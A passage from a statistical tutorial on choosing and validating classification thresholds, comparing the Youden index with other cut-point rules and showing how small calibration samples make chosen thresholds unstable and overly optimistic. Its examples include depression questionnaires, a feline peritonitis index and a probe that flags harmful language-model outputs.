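| 2.3 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1.9 | 3 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1.7 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10% | **0.70** |
| 1.2 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 30% | **0.70** |
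| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 0.60 |

Below a threshold of 0.7, J can only fall because the probe already flags every harmful output. J reaches its maximum of 0.70 at thresholds of both 1.4 and 0.7, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Klotsche and colleagues describe J as the vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. They also note that its maximum is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the positives' and the negatives' scores.

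### The price hidden in the index

The two thresholds tie in the small sample because J gives equal weight to sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold from 1.4 to 0.7 raises both by 20 percentage points, so J stays the same. In 100,000 outputs of which 100 are harmful, however, the same increases would mean catching 20 more harmful outputs and flagging 19,980 more safe ones. Weighting the two rates equally therefore means counting 999 false alarms as equal to one missed harmful output.

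The same figure follows from the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio of the score at each point. J is highest where the slope is 1, so the likelihood ratio at the Youden threshold is 1. In the running example that happens at a score of 1.00, where J is 0.68. The cost-minimising rule requires a likelihood ratio of 1 only when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − base rate) / base rate

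which is 999 when the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

Smits derives this result algebraically and compares it with two statements in Youden's original paper. Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" and that it does not depend on the relative sizes of the two groups. The formula for J contains no base rate, but Smits shows that the two errors count equally only if half of the population is positive. In an invented example with three possible cut-offs, J gives the same cut-off whether 25% or 75% of people have the disease. This treats one missed patient as equal to three false alarms at 25%, and one false alarm as equal to three missed patients at 75%. Someone who considered the two errors equally bad would have used different cut-offs in the two populations. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would care more or less about a missed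 lung cancer depending on whether men or women are being tested.

Smits objects only to using J as a default. If a disease is rare and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor, a health system wants high sensitivity and can tolerate many false alarms, which is roughly what J provides. A probe that passes its alarms to a second classifier that takes little compute is in a similar position, and it could be reasonable there to count one miss as 999 false alarms. But if harmful outputs became ten times rarer, the Youden threshold would stay at 1.00 and the implied weight of a miss would rise to 9,999 false alarms, although a miss would be no worse than before.

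### Other rules and what they optimise

In the formulas below, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The last column gives the threshold for the running example.

| Rule | Threshold to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Youden index | Highest Se + Sp − 1 | 1.00 |
| Closest to the top left corner | Lowest (1 − Se)² + (1 − Sp)² | 1.00 |
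| Product | Highest Se × Sp | 1.00 |
| Index of union | Lowest abs(Se − AUC) + abs(Sp − AUC) | 1.00 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | Highest (Se × Sp) / ((1 − Se) × (1 − Sp)) | No maximum |
| F1 | Highest 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 3.12 |
| Fixed sensitivity, here 95% | Highest threshold that reaches it | 0.36 |
| Fixed specificity, here 99% | Lowest threshold that reaches it | 2.33 |

The first four rules agree here because both groups' scores are normal with the same spread. *Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers* notes that in this case the Youden, product and corner rules share one true cut-point, halfway between the two means, where the density curves cross. Agreement among these rules in a paper's results may therefore show only that the two groups have similar spreads.

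**The corner rule** picks the point on the curve with the shortest straight-line distance to the corner where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false alarms. Because it squares the two error rates, it penalises one large error more than two moderate ones with the same sum. The weight it implicitly gives to a miss depends on the curve, because the likelihood ratio at the chosen point equals the false-alarm rate divided by the miss rate. Few operators could justify weighting their errors by that ratio.

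The product of sensitivity and specificity has a clearer meaning. It is the probability that the threshold correctly classifies both a randomly chosen positive and a randomly chosen negative. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* therefore calls it the concordance probability method. In deployment, though, positives and negatives don't arrive in equal numbers. With 999 safe outputs for every harmful one, the product predicts the reviewers' workload no better than J does.

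**The index of union**, from *Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis*, favours thresholds where sensitivity and specificity are both close to the AUC. It suits someone who wants the two rates balanced, but there is no obvious reason to want a sensitivity near the AUC.

**The diagnostic odds ratio** is the likelihood ratio of an alarm divided by the likelihood ratio of no alarm. It summarises a fixed two-by-two table well but is a bad way to choose a threshold. In the running example it is 28 at a threshold of 1.00, 43 at 2.00, 139 at 3.00 and over 700 at 4.00, where the probe catches only 2 of the 100 harmful outputs. It rises in the same way as the threshold falls below 1.00, so it is lowest where J is highest. The problem is even more obvious in a small sample, where any threshold that produces no false alarms or no misses puts a zero in the denominator and makes the ratio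 infinite. Five of the nine thresholds in the table of 15 outputs do this (3.1, 2.3, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.6). Smits explains that the odds ratio favours sensitivity for some tests and specificity for others, depending on which the test is better at, so nobody can tell what it is optimising.

The same thing happens with clinical data. In *Comparison of methods of optimal cut-point selection for biomarkers in diagnostic medicine*, Hassanzad, Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues (2025) used three laboratory measurements to distinguish 60 pregnant women with premature rupture of the membranes from 60 without it. For creatinine, with an AUC of 0.954, the first four rules in the table all gave a cut-off of 21.22 µmol/L. The odds ratio gave 40.66, at which sensitivity was low. For each of the other two measurements, whose AUCs were above 0.97, all five rules gave the same cut-off because the two groups barely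 overlapped.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often report its highest value. It ignores true negatives, which suits search tasks, where nobody counts the irrelevant documents that were not returned. Flagging one more case raises F1 only if its probability of being positive exceeds half the current F1. In the running example the best F1 is 0.129, so the threshold falls where an output has a 6.5% chance of being harmful, at a score of 3.12. The probe then catches 13 harmful outputs and raises about 90 false alarms. This threshold implies that a miss is only about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that few people would choose for serious misuse.

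Unlike J, F1 depends on the base rate, so the threshold that maximizes F1 on a balanced test set is wrong when positives are rare. If half of the outputs were harmful, the best F1 threshold would be 0.84. An operator who used it on real traffic would get about 20,000 false alarms per 100,000 outputs.

**Fixing the sensitivity or the specificity** is the most transparent of these rules. Fixing the specificity is the same as setting a false-alarm budget. Fixing the sensitivity suits cases where a regulator or a contract requires a minimum detection rate, but false alarms can rise steeply as that minimum increases, so whoever sets it should check the ROC curve first. In the running example, a sensitivity of 95% means about 36,000 false alarms and a sensitivity of 99% about 63,000, which is more than 6,000 additional false alarms for each of the 4 additional harmful outputs caught.

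### When the rules disagree

The first four rules no longer agree when the two groups' scores have different spreads. Suppose the scores of safe outputs still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but those of harmful outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. This could happen if some harmful outputs are blatant and others are well disguised. The AUC is then 0.81.

| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms |
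|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 1.24 | 65% | 89% | 65 | about 10,800 |
| Product | 1.07 | 68% | 86% | 68 | about 14,200 |
| Closest to the corner | 0.89 | 71% | 81% | 71 | about 18,600 |

The index of union also gives 0.89. The corner threshold catches about 6 more harmful outputs than the Youden threshold but raises nearly 8,000 more false alarms, or about 1,270 for each extra harmful output caught.

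The epidemiologists Neil Perkins and Enrique Schisterman argued in 2006 that researchers should settle such disagreements in favour of J. Maximising J minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which can be read directly as a rate of misclassification. The corner rule minimises the sum of their squares, a geometric quantity that doesn't correspond to any number of misclassified people. Whenever the two rules disagree, the two error rates add up to more at the corner threshold than at the Youden threshold (0.48 against 0.46 in the example).

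The argument is right about the squares, but "misclassification" here means the sum of the error rates in the two groups. That sum is proportional to the share of all cases classified wrongly only if half of the cases are positive. If 90% of the outputs were harmful, the corner threshold would misclassify 28% of all outputs and the Youden threshold 33%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, flagging almost nothing would misclassify the fewest outputs. J has a clear interpretation, but using it to choose a threshold still involves a judgement about how to weigh the two groups.

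One argument for the corner and product rules is that J does not reflect how errors are divided between two groups, such as patients with and without a disease. A screen with 100% sensitivity and 40% specificity has a J of 0.40, and so does one with 70% of each. Someone who must answer to both groups may reasonably refuse to let either bear nearly all the errors. Both rules rank the balanced screen higher. In the sample of 15 outputs, they also break the tie in favour of the threshold of 1.4.

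The choice between these rules hardly matters to an operator who has a definite idea of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. With the wider spread of harmful scores, the loss-minimising threshold is 2.46, and the total loss is about 6,600 per 100,000 outputs. The total loss is about 14,300 at the Youden threshold and about 21,500 at the corner threshold, both higher than the 10,000 with no probe.

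### How accurately each rule finds its own threshold

The alternatives may be easier to estimate from limited data. Hassanzad and colleagues tested this by simulation, drawing scores from pairs of normal, gamma and exponential distributions with AUCs of roughly 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Each sample had 50, 100 or 200 cases in each group, or 50 positives with 100, 150 or 200 negatives. They repeated each set-up 1,000 times and compared each rule's estimated thresholds with its true threshold.

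When scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the first four rules have the same true threshold, so their errors can be compared directly. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the reported mean squared error) with 50 cases in each group, measured in standard deviations of the scores.

| AUC | True threshold | Youden index | Corner | Product | Index of union |
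|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| About 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| About 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The Youden threshold has the largest error in every row. With 200 cases in each group and an AUC of about 0.90, its error falls to 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the corner rule. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which suggests that J may have less bias and a smaller mean squared error when the AUC is high.

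The index of union has small errors because it gives the Youden threshold with the search restricted to thresholds at which neither the sensitivity nor the specificity exceeds the AUC. Where both rates are below the AUC, their total distance from it is smallest when J is largest. Where one rate is above the AUC, the total distance equals the gap between the two rates, which shrinks as the threshold moves back towards the middle. For the weakest signal in the simulation, the restricted range runs only from about 0.12 to 0.28, so a large error is unlikely. The restriction helps when the true Youden threshold is inside the range, as it is with equal spreads, and causes a systematic error when it is outside.

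Comparisons are harder to interpret for skewed scores because the rules can have different true thresholds. With exponential scores, 50 cases in each group and the lowest AUC, Hassanzad and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.40 for the Youden threshold, 0.30 for the product, 0.22 for the corner rule and 0.09 for the index of union. But the biases they report imply a true threshold of about 2.4 for the Youden index and about 1.8 for the product and the index of union. An operator who wanted the highest J would gain little from an accurate estimate of a different threshold. With gamma scores, the 95% confidence intervals for the index of union also contained the true threshold only 77% to 89% of the time.

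The diagnostic odds ratio did worst everywhere, with mean squared errors of around 100 when scores were normally distributed with equal spread. Those figures are probably poor evidence about sampling error. The reported biases imply that the "true" threshold was about 8.2, more than six standard deviations above the mean of even the highest-scoring positives. The odds ratio has no maximum for these distributions, so 8.2 presumably reflects where the numerical search stopped. The conclusion that nobody should set thresholds this way is still sound.

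The simulation supports using the corner rule only if the two groups' scores are close to normal with similar spreads and the operator wants the threshold where the two curves cross. The corner rule then estimates that threshold more accurately than direct maximisation of J. Positives made up at least 20% of every simulated sample and numbered at least 50, so the results are less informative about screening for rare harms with a handful of known examples.

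### Matching the rule to the situation

| Rule | Situation it suits |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | The operator knows the base rate and can give at least a rough price for a miss |
| Fixed specificity | Reviewing capacity or users' tolerance limits the number of false alarms |
| Fixed sensitivity | A minimum detection rate is mandatory and the operator can afford the resulting alarms |
| Youden index | Researchers are comparing tests, or a miss really is worth about (1 − base rate) / base rate false alarms |
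| Closest to the corner | Neither group should bear a very high error rate, or the sample is small and the two spreads are similar |
| Product | The aim is to classify both members of a positive–negative pair correctly |
| Index of union | Sensitivity and specificity should be nearly equal, and the scores are not strongly skewed |
| F1 | The task is a search in which true negatives don't matter, and the calibration set has the real base rate |
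| Diagnostic odds ratio | Describing a test whose threshold is already fixed, never choosing the threshold |

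## How small samples make a chosen threshold unstable

The rules for picking a point on the ROC curve assume that the operator knows the curve. In practice, a team labels a limited number of cases, the calibration set, and picks the threshold that looks best on them. The team would probably have chosen a different threshold if it had labeled other cases from the same traffic. The chosen threshold will also usually perform worse on new cases than on the calibration set, a gap that statisticians call optimism.

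Testing a threshold on new cases gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, but the threshold itself still depends on which cases happened to be in the original small sample.

### Why the chosen threshold moves

In the running example, the true J curve is almost flat on either side of its maximum at 1.00:

| Threshold | True J | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
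| 0.70 | 0.661 | 90% | 24% | about 24,200 |
| 0.85 | 0.677 | 87% | 20% | about 19,700 |
| 1.00 | 0.683 | 84% | 16% | about 15,850 |
| 1.15 | 0.677 | 80% | 13% | about 12,500 |
| 1.30 | 0.661 | 76% | 10% | about 9,700 |

J stays within about 0.02 of its maximum over this whole range, while the number of false alarms falls by 60%.

In a small sample, the measured curve is jagged. Raising the threshold past a harmful output's score lowers measured J by one step, because the probe now misses that output, while raising it past a safe output's score increases measured J by one step. With 50 outputs in each group, each step is 0.02, about as large as the difference in true J between thresholds of 1.00 and 1.30.

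On average, such a sample has 4.2 harmful and 3.1 safe outputs that score between 1.00 and 1.30, so measured J should fall by about 0.02 over that range. But it is not unusual for a sample to have three harmful and five safe outputs there, and J then rises by 0.04. In about 27% of samples of this size, J is higher at 1.30 than at 1.00, and in another 14% the two are equal. A sample seldom identifies the best threshold, because measured J there must also be higher than at every other nearby score.

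### Why more data helps so slowly

Halving the error of the Youden threshold takes about eight times the data, compared with four times for an ordinary average, whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

In the running example, a threshold at distance d from the best one has a true J about 0.242 × d² lower. When a sample is used to compare the two thresholds, the noise comes only from outputs that score between them, and the number of these is proportional to d. With n outputs in each group, the standard deviation of the noise is about √(0.484 × d / n). This is much larger than the true difference when d is very small, but the true difference grows faster as d increases. The chosen threshold usually lies within the distance at which the two are about equal. At that distance, d² is proportional to √(d/n), so d is proportional to 1/∛n, and halving it requires 2³ = 8 times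 as many outputs.

Kim and Pollard (1990) developed the general theory for estimates of this kind, which maximise a quantity measured on a sample, in *Cube Root Asymptotics*. Their examples don't include the Youden index, but Mohammadi and van de Geer later used the theory to derive the cube-root rate for the threshold that makes the fewest errors on a sample, as described in *Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds* (Merkl and Mohammadi, 2007). If the sample has equal numbers of positives and negatives, this threshold also has the highest J.

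In *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, Hsieh and Turnbull (1996) reached a compatible result for the threshold that maximises the Youden index. They estimated it from the raw data and also after smoothing the two groups' distributions. According to Yuan, Li and Wu (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point*, Hsieh and Turnbull showed that both estimates converge more slowly than the square-root rate.

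The cube-root result requires that scores be continuous and that the two density curves cross at a single point with different slopes. Merkl and Mohammadi prove that no estimation method can achieve a faster rate if it assumes little more than this. Methods that assume more about the shape of the curves can converge faster if those assumptions are right.

Applying the theory to the running example gives the following approximate figures. The typical error is the root mean square distance from 1.00.

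| Outputs in each group | Typical error of the threshold | Middle 95% of chosen thresholds | False-alarm rates over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.45 to 1.55 | 33% to 6% |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 23% to 10% |
| 3,200 | 0.07 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 19% to 13% |

These are large-sample approximations, so the first row could be some way off, but it agrees well with the typical errors of 0.27 and 0.17 that Hassanzad and colleagues found with 50 and 200 cases in each group, for a signal with a similar AUC. Four times the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of four, whereas the error of an average would have fallen by a factor of two.

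Extra safe outputs are usually easy to collect, but they help only up to a point because the noise from the harmful outputs remains. In the example, 50 harmful outputs with an unlimited number of safe ones give the same scatter as 100 of each. A team with 50 known harmful outputs could therefore label a million safe ones and reduce the typical error only from 0.28 to about 0.22.

A stronger signal does not remove this instability either. Hirschfeld and do Brasil (2014), in *A simulation study into the performance of "optimal" diagnostic thresholds*, warn in their subtitle that "large" effect sizes are not enough. The running example suggests one reason. Suppose the harmful outputs had a mean of 4 instead of 2, which would raise the AUC from 0.92 to 0.998. With 50 outputs in each group, the typical error of the threshold would still be about 0.29. The groups would overlap so little that few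 outputs would score near the crossing point, so the team would have almost no data for locating it. The middle 95% of chosen thresholds would have false-alarm rates from 0.5% to about 8%, even though the probe would be nearly perfect.

### Why the measured accuracy is too high

For a threshold fixed in advance, the J measured on a random sample can be too high or too low, but it is correct on average. When a team instead picks the threshold with the highest measured J, that threshold ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its J happened to come out high in that sample, so its J tends to be lower on new cases.

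The 15 labelled outputs used earlier to calculate J by hand are an example of this. Measured J was highest at thresholds of 1.4 and 0.7, where it was 0.70. On new outputs from the same distributions, J would be 0.65 at the first threshold and 0.66 at the second. Even the best possible threshold would have a J of only 0.68, which is below the measured value.

The scores that gave the highest J in that sample both belonged to harmful outputs. Between two neighbouring harmful outputs, raising the threshold past safe outputs can only improve measured J, so the best threshold is always the score of a harmful output. The chosen threshold is therefore just low enough to catch that output and usually just high enough to pass one or more safe outputs, but it will not separate new outputs as neatly.

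With 50 outputs in each group, the same approximation as before gives an average measured J of about 0.74 at the chosen threshold, but an average of about 0.66 on new outputs. With 400 in each group, the figures are 0.70 and 0.68. Eight times the data therefore cuts the optimism, the gap between the two figures, from about 0.08 to 0.02, which is a faster decline than that of the threshold's scatter.

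Even a useless signal looks slightly useful after such a search. If a probe's scores had nothing to do with harm, true J would be zero at every threshold, but the highest measured J would average 0.12 with 50 outputs in each group and 0.23 with 10.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, used simulation to measure optimism. They varied the sample size, the distribution of test results and the prevalence of disease, chose each cut-off by the Youden index, and compared the estimates with the true values. In one setting, the true sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, as in the running example at 1.00. The estimates of both would be about 90% in studies with 40 participants and 86% in studies with 200. A true J of 0.68 would therefore appear as 0.80 in the smaller studies and 0.72 in the larger ones. For a given sample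 size, the distribution of test results made little difference to the bias.

Optimism is proportionally worse for weak signals. Yuan and colleagues simulated skewed scores with a true J of 0.2 and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The maximum J measured on the raw data was on average 40% too high (0.28 instead of 0.20) with 50 cases in each group, 27% too high with 100 and 18% too high with 200. With 200 cases in all, the overstatement rose from 27% for an even split to about 33% for a split of 150 to 50, whichever group was larger.

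### Resampling real depression questionnaires

Real scores may not follow the distribution a statistician chooses for a simulation. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* by drawing samples from real questionnaire responses. They pooled 100 studies of the PHQ-9 with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as an entire population whose correct answers were known. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 participants, and chose the Youden cut-off in each sample.

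In the full pool, the best cut-off was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. That cut-off is lower than the usual 10, partly because the pool mixes studies that used different diagnostic interviews. Levis and colleagues do not recommend it for clinical use, and the experiment used it only as the correct answer for that population.

In samples of 100, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 on a scale that ends at 27. Only 17% matched the true cut-off of 8, and 45% were between 7 and 9. In samples of 1,000, the cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11, with 33% at 8 and 79% between 7 and 9. So even with 1,000 participants, more than most studies of the questionnaire have, two-thirds of studies would report a cut-off different from the true one.

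Accuracy at the chosen cut-off was also too high, and nearly all of the excess was in sensitivity. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the full pool's values at a cut-off of 8.

| Participants per sample | Sensitivity, chosen cut-off | Specificity, chosen cut-off | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 | Specificity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
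| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

These figures understate the optimism in J because they compare each sample's measurements with the best cut-off's performance in the population. A clinic that adopted a sample's own cut-off would usually get a lower J than the best cut-off gives.

Specificity barely moved, mainly because the samples contained far more people without depression than with it. A sample of 100 had about 10 people with depression and 90 without, so each person with depression accounted for about 10 points of sensitivity, while each of the others accounted for about 1 point of specificity. At a cut-off of 8, the standard error in such a sample is about 13 points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity. Most of the chance variation was therefore in sensitivity, and choosing the cut-off with the highest J tended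 to select sensitivities that were high by chance. Levis and colleagues also point to the shape of the distributions. Scores of people without depression bunch near the bottom of the scale, with half of them between 1 and 6, while scores of people with depression are widely spread. A search could therefore often gain a lot of sensitivity while losing little specificity.

Single samples can also have large errors even when the average error is near zero. When the chosen cut-off was 5 or below, the measured specificity was 16 to 17 points lower than the population's value at 8. When it was 11 or above, the measured specificity was 9 to 11 points higher. These errors cancelled out across the 1,000 samples, but a researcher has only one sample. Sensitivity moved in the opposite direction, though not symmetrically. It was too high on average even in samples where the chosen cut-off was exactly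 8, presumably because 8 is more likely to be chosen when it happens to detect an unusually high share of the depressed people in the sample.

The last two columns of the table show the results when every sample used a cut-off of 8 instead of searching for the best one. The average errors were close to zero at all four sizes, because the share of depressed people above a fixed score is an unbiased estimate of the population's share. The largest average error was −0.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval reaches zero. A small study with a prespecified cut-off can still be far off, because its standard error is still 13 points. But its errors are as likely to make the questionnaire look worse as better, so averaging many such studies removes them, whereas averaging doesn't remove the bias in studies that each chose their own best cut-off.

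An earlier study, summarised by Levis and colleagues, applied the same method to 13,255 people who had completed the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. Sensitivity was overestimated by about 7 percentage points in the smaller samples and 1 point in the larger ones, while specificity was underestimated by about 1 point in both. The best cut-off in the full population was 11, and the method picked it in 30% of samples of 100 and 71% of samples of 1,000. With samples of 1,000, it found the best cut-off much more often than it did for the PHQ-9, presumably because the PHQ-9's J is almost the same at two or three neighbouring cut-offs.

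Both questionnaires give whole-number scores, so the cube-root rate doesn't strictly apply to them. With enough participants, nearly every sample would pick the best whole number, and the error would vanish instead of shrinking gradually. The resampling results show that this takes well over 1,000 participants when one in ten has depression.

Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, reviewed the methodological literature and found that researchers often derive and evaluate a threshold on the same data, that they seldom acknowledge the consequence of doing so, and that their studies are often rated "low risk of bias" anyway. Some reviewers who apply QUADAS-2, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, assume that a stated threshold was fixed in advance.

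### A stable AUC beside an unstable threshold

A reassuring confidence interval for the AUC gives little information about the threshold. Lopes, Sampaio and colleagues (2026) reported both in *Beyond Modified Transudates*, which tested an index for feline infectious peritonitis, a disease some cats develop after infection with a coronavirus. The index combines two laboratory measurements of the fluid that collects in a cat's abdomen or chest. The group had previously derived a threshold of 7.54 from 50 samples. They then applied it unchanged to 176 new ones, 92 of which had tested positive for the virus.

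They also used the bootstrap to estimate how much the chosen threshold would vary from sample to sample. The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing cases from the existing data with replacement. Across 3,000 resamples, the middle 95% of AUCs fell between 0.924 and 0.990, and the Youden threshold ranged from 3.62 to 17.42.

The AUC is more stable than the threshold because every sample contributes to it. With 92 positives and 84 negatives, it averages over 7,728 pairs of one positive and one negative, and one unusual cat changes only a small share of them. The threshold depends on the cats whose scores lie near the crossing point, and this study had very few. The median index was 45.9 among the positives and 1.2 among the negatives, and three-quarters of the positives scored above 25. Much of the range from 3.62 to 17.42 is therefore nearly empty, and moving the threshold across it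 affects fewer cats than its width suggests.

Lopes and colleagues found that thresholds of 6.30 and 7.54 gave the same sensitivity, specificity and J on their data. But using the original unrounded threshold of 7.542 instead of 7.54 would have missed one more positive cat, lowering sensitivity from 97.8% to 96.7%. Both results occur because the measured curve is level between observed scores and jumps at each one.

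The chosen threshold fell between 6.17 and 6.36 in half of the resamples. This is weak evidence that the choice is usually safe, because every bootstrap resample reuses scores from the original 176 cats, so the same few values are chosen repeatedly. A new group of cats would have new scores. The standard bootstrap is also known to misestimate the scatter of cube-root estimates, even in large samples, so the range from 3.62 to 17.42 is better read as a warning of instability than as an exact interval.

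The study of 176 cats also suggests optimism. Specificity was 100% on the 50 samples used to choose the threshold and 88.1% on the new ones. Much of the fall occurred because the first study excluded fluid with bacterial infection, which causes many false alarms. Among new samples without such infection, specificity was 93.8%. Optimism and chance could each explain some of the remaining difference.

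### When chance looks like a subgroup difference

Researchers who find an unusual cut-off can easily attribute it to differences in their patients. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires in which the median study had 194 participants, about 20 of them depressed. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their population.

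Chance alone would produce much the same variation in best cut-offs across studies. All the samples in the PHQ-9 experiment came from one population, yet 83% of those with 100 participants and 67% of those with 1,000 missed that population's best cut-off. Best cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in the random samples of 100, a slightly wider range than the 3 to 18 found across the 100 real studies in the pool.

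A company that monitors a language model could make the same mistake. Suppose it chooses separate Youden thresholds for English and French outputs, using 50 harmful and 50 safe outputs in each language, and scores are distributed identically in both. The two thresholds would still typically differ by about 0.4. If one were 0.8 and the other 1.2, the company might conclude that the probe behaves differently in French, and would have false-alarm rates of 21% in one language and 12% in the other without good reason. Splitting the data also makes each threshold about 26% less precise than a shared one.

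A better test is to apply one fixed threshold to both groups and compare the error rates. Levis and colleagues found that samples agreed closely with the population when all used the same threshold. They also cite several large pooled analyses in which participants' characteristics made no substantial difference to the accuracy of depression questionnaires.

Comparing subgroups at one fixed threshold can reveal real differences without choosing a threshold for each subgroup. Among the cats without the virus, the fixed threshold of 7.54 gave a false alarm for 6 of 19 with bacterial infection and 4 of 65 without it. The difference in specificity was 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 48. Lopes and colleagues treat this as an association, since infection tended to occur with other features of the fluid. For the PHQ-9, it took a full pooled analysis of tens of thousands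 of participants to establish that the best cut-off was 10 when researchers used semi-structured interviews and 8 when they used fully structured ones.

Data-driven cut-offs also distort later reviews, because researchers often publish accuracy figures only for the cut-offs that performed well in their sample. A study will tend to report a high cut-off, with an inflated sensitivity, if its depressed participants happened to score high, and a low cut-off if they scored low. Levis and colleagues note that published sensitivity is therefore too high for cut-offs above the standard one and too low for those below it. Reporting every cut-off would remove this bias.

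### When the flat top makes instability harmless

Much of this movement arguably does not matter. The threshold moves easily because J is nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds, so a team that ends up at 0.70 or 1.30 instead of 1.00 gets almost the same J. Theory supports this, since Merkl and Mohammadi show that the extra classification error from a misplaced threshold can shrink at the rate n^(-2/3), where n is the sample size, while the error in the threshold itself shrinks only at the rate n^(-1/3). With 50 outputs in each group, the running example's threshold is typically off by 0.28, but the average loss in true J is only about 0.02.

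Some researchers use the flat top deliberately. *Discriminative Cut-Offs, Concurrent Criterion Validity, and Test–Retest Reliability*, a study of the Oxford Vaccine Hesitancy Scale, *Discriminative Cut-Offs, Concurrent Criterion Validity, and Test–Retest Reliability* 

is one example. Its researchers listed every cut-off whose J was within 0.01 of the highest, and from that list chose the lowest one that kept specificity at 75% or more in the majority of their samples. In the running example, the same margin of 0.01 would allow any threshold from 0.80 to 1.20. The operator could then choose within that range on other grounds, such as how many alarms reviewers can read.

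The reply fails when the operator cares about something other than J. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, thresholds of 0.70 and 1.30 produce weighted errors equivalent to about 25,100 and 12,100 false alarms per 100,000 outputs, although their J is identical. The weighted error is nearly flat around its minimum, at a threshold of about 2.15, but neither threshold is in that region.

An unstable cut-off can matter even when J stays the same, if one of the two error rates has consequences of its own. *Quantifying the variability of optimal cutpoints and reference values for diagnostic measures* (Hirschfeld, 2014) simulated replications of a published study that had set a cut-off for the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire. The best cut-off in a replication could fall anywhere from 14 to 21. At 14, the questionnaire would label 15% of healthy adults as depressed, and at 21 only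 2%. A clinic that has to interview everyone who screens positive would therefore face about seven times as many unnecessary interviews at the lower cut-off.

A flat peak in J also doesn't make the reported J less optimistic. A team may lose only 0.02 of true J by choosing the wrong threshold and still report a J that is 0.08 too high. Anyone who uses that figure to plan staffing or promise a detection rate will be disappointed. The flat peak doesn't help operators with a strict false-alarm budget either, because a threshold for a 1% budget depends on the few highest-scoring safe outputs, far from the region where J is flat.

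## Estimating a steadier threshold and testing it fairly

A team with a small calibration set can estimate the threshold using a method whose results vary less from sample to sample than picking the threshold with the highest measured J. It should then test the threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it, because a more stable threshold can still perform poorly.

Thiele and Hirschfeld (2021) describe *cutpointr*, a free R package that implements most of the estimators below. They tested seven of them in 108 simulated scenarios, which used normal, lognormal and gamma scores, a true J between 0.2 and 0.8, and samples of 30 to 1,000 cases, half of them positive. For each scenario, they drew 10,000 samples and recorded the median distance between the estimated and the true Youden threshold. The baseline was the empirical method, the usual search over observed scores.

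### Using a threshold that already exists

The first thing to try is a threshold fixed before seeing the new data, such as one from an earlier study or a pooled analysis. Chance variation in the new sample cannot change it, and the error rates measured at that threshold are correct on average, as they were when Levis and colleagues kept the PHQ-9 cut-off at 8. A team with several labelled sets of its own can pool them and choose one threshold for all.

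Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, cite a review of the Beck Depression Inventory in which 27 studies reported 17 different best cut-offs, ranging from 7 to 27. The smallest study had 112 participants and six positive cases. Another small study would be more useful if it tested one of these cut-offs than if it proposed a new one.

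An existing threshold is suitable only if a score means the same thing in both populations and the earlier team wanted the same trade-off. Retraining a probe can change the scale of its scores, and a Youden threshold is no use to an operator who can accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The new sample can be used to check the existing threshold. At a threshold of 1.00 in the running example, about 16 of 100 safe outputs are expected to trigger an alarm. A count of 12 or 20 is no reason to move the threshold, but 30 would be more than three standard errors above the expected count.

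### Fitting a distribution to each class

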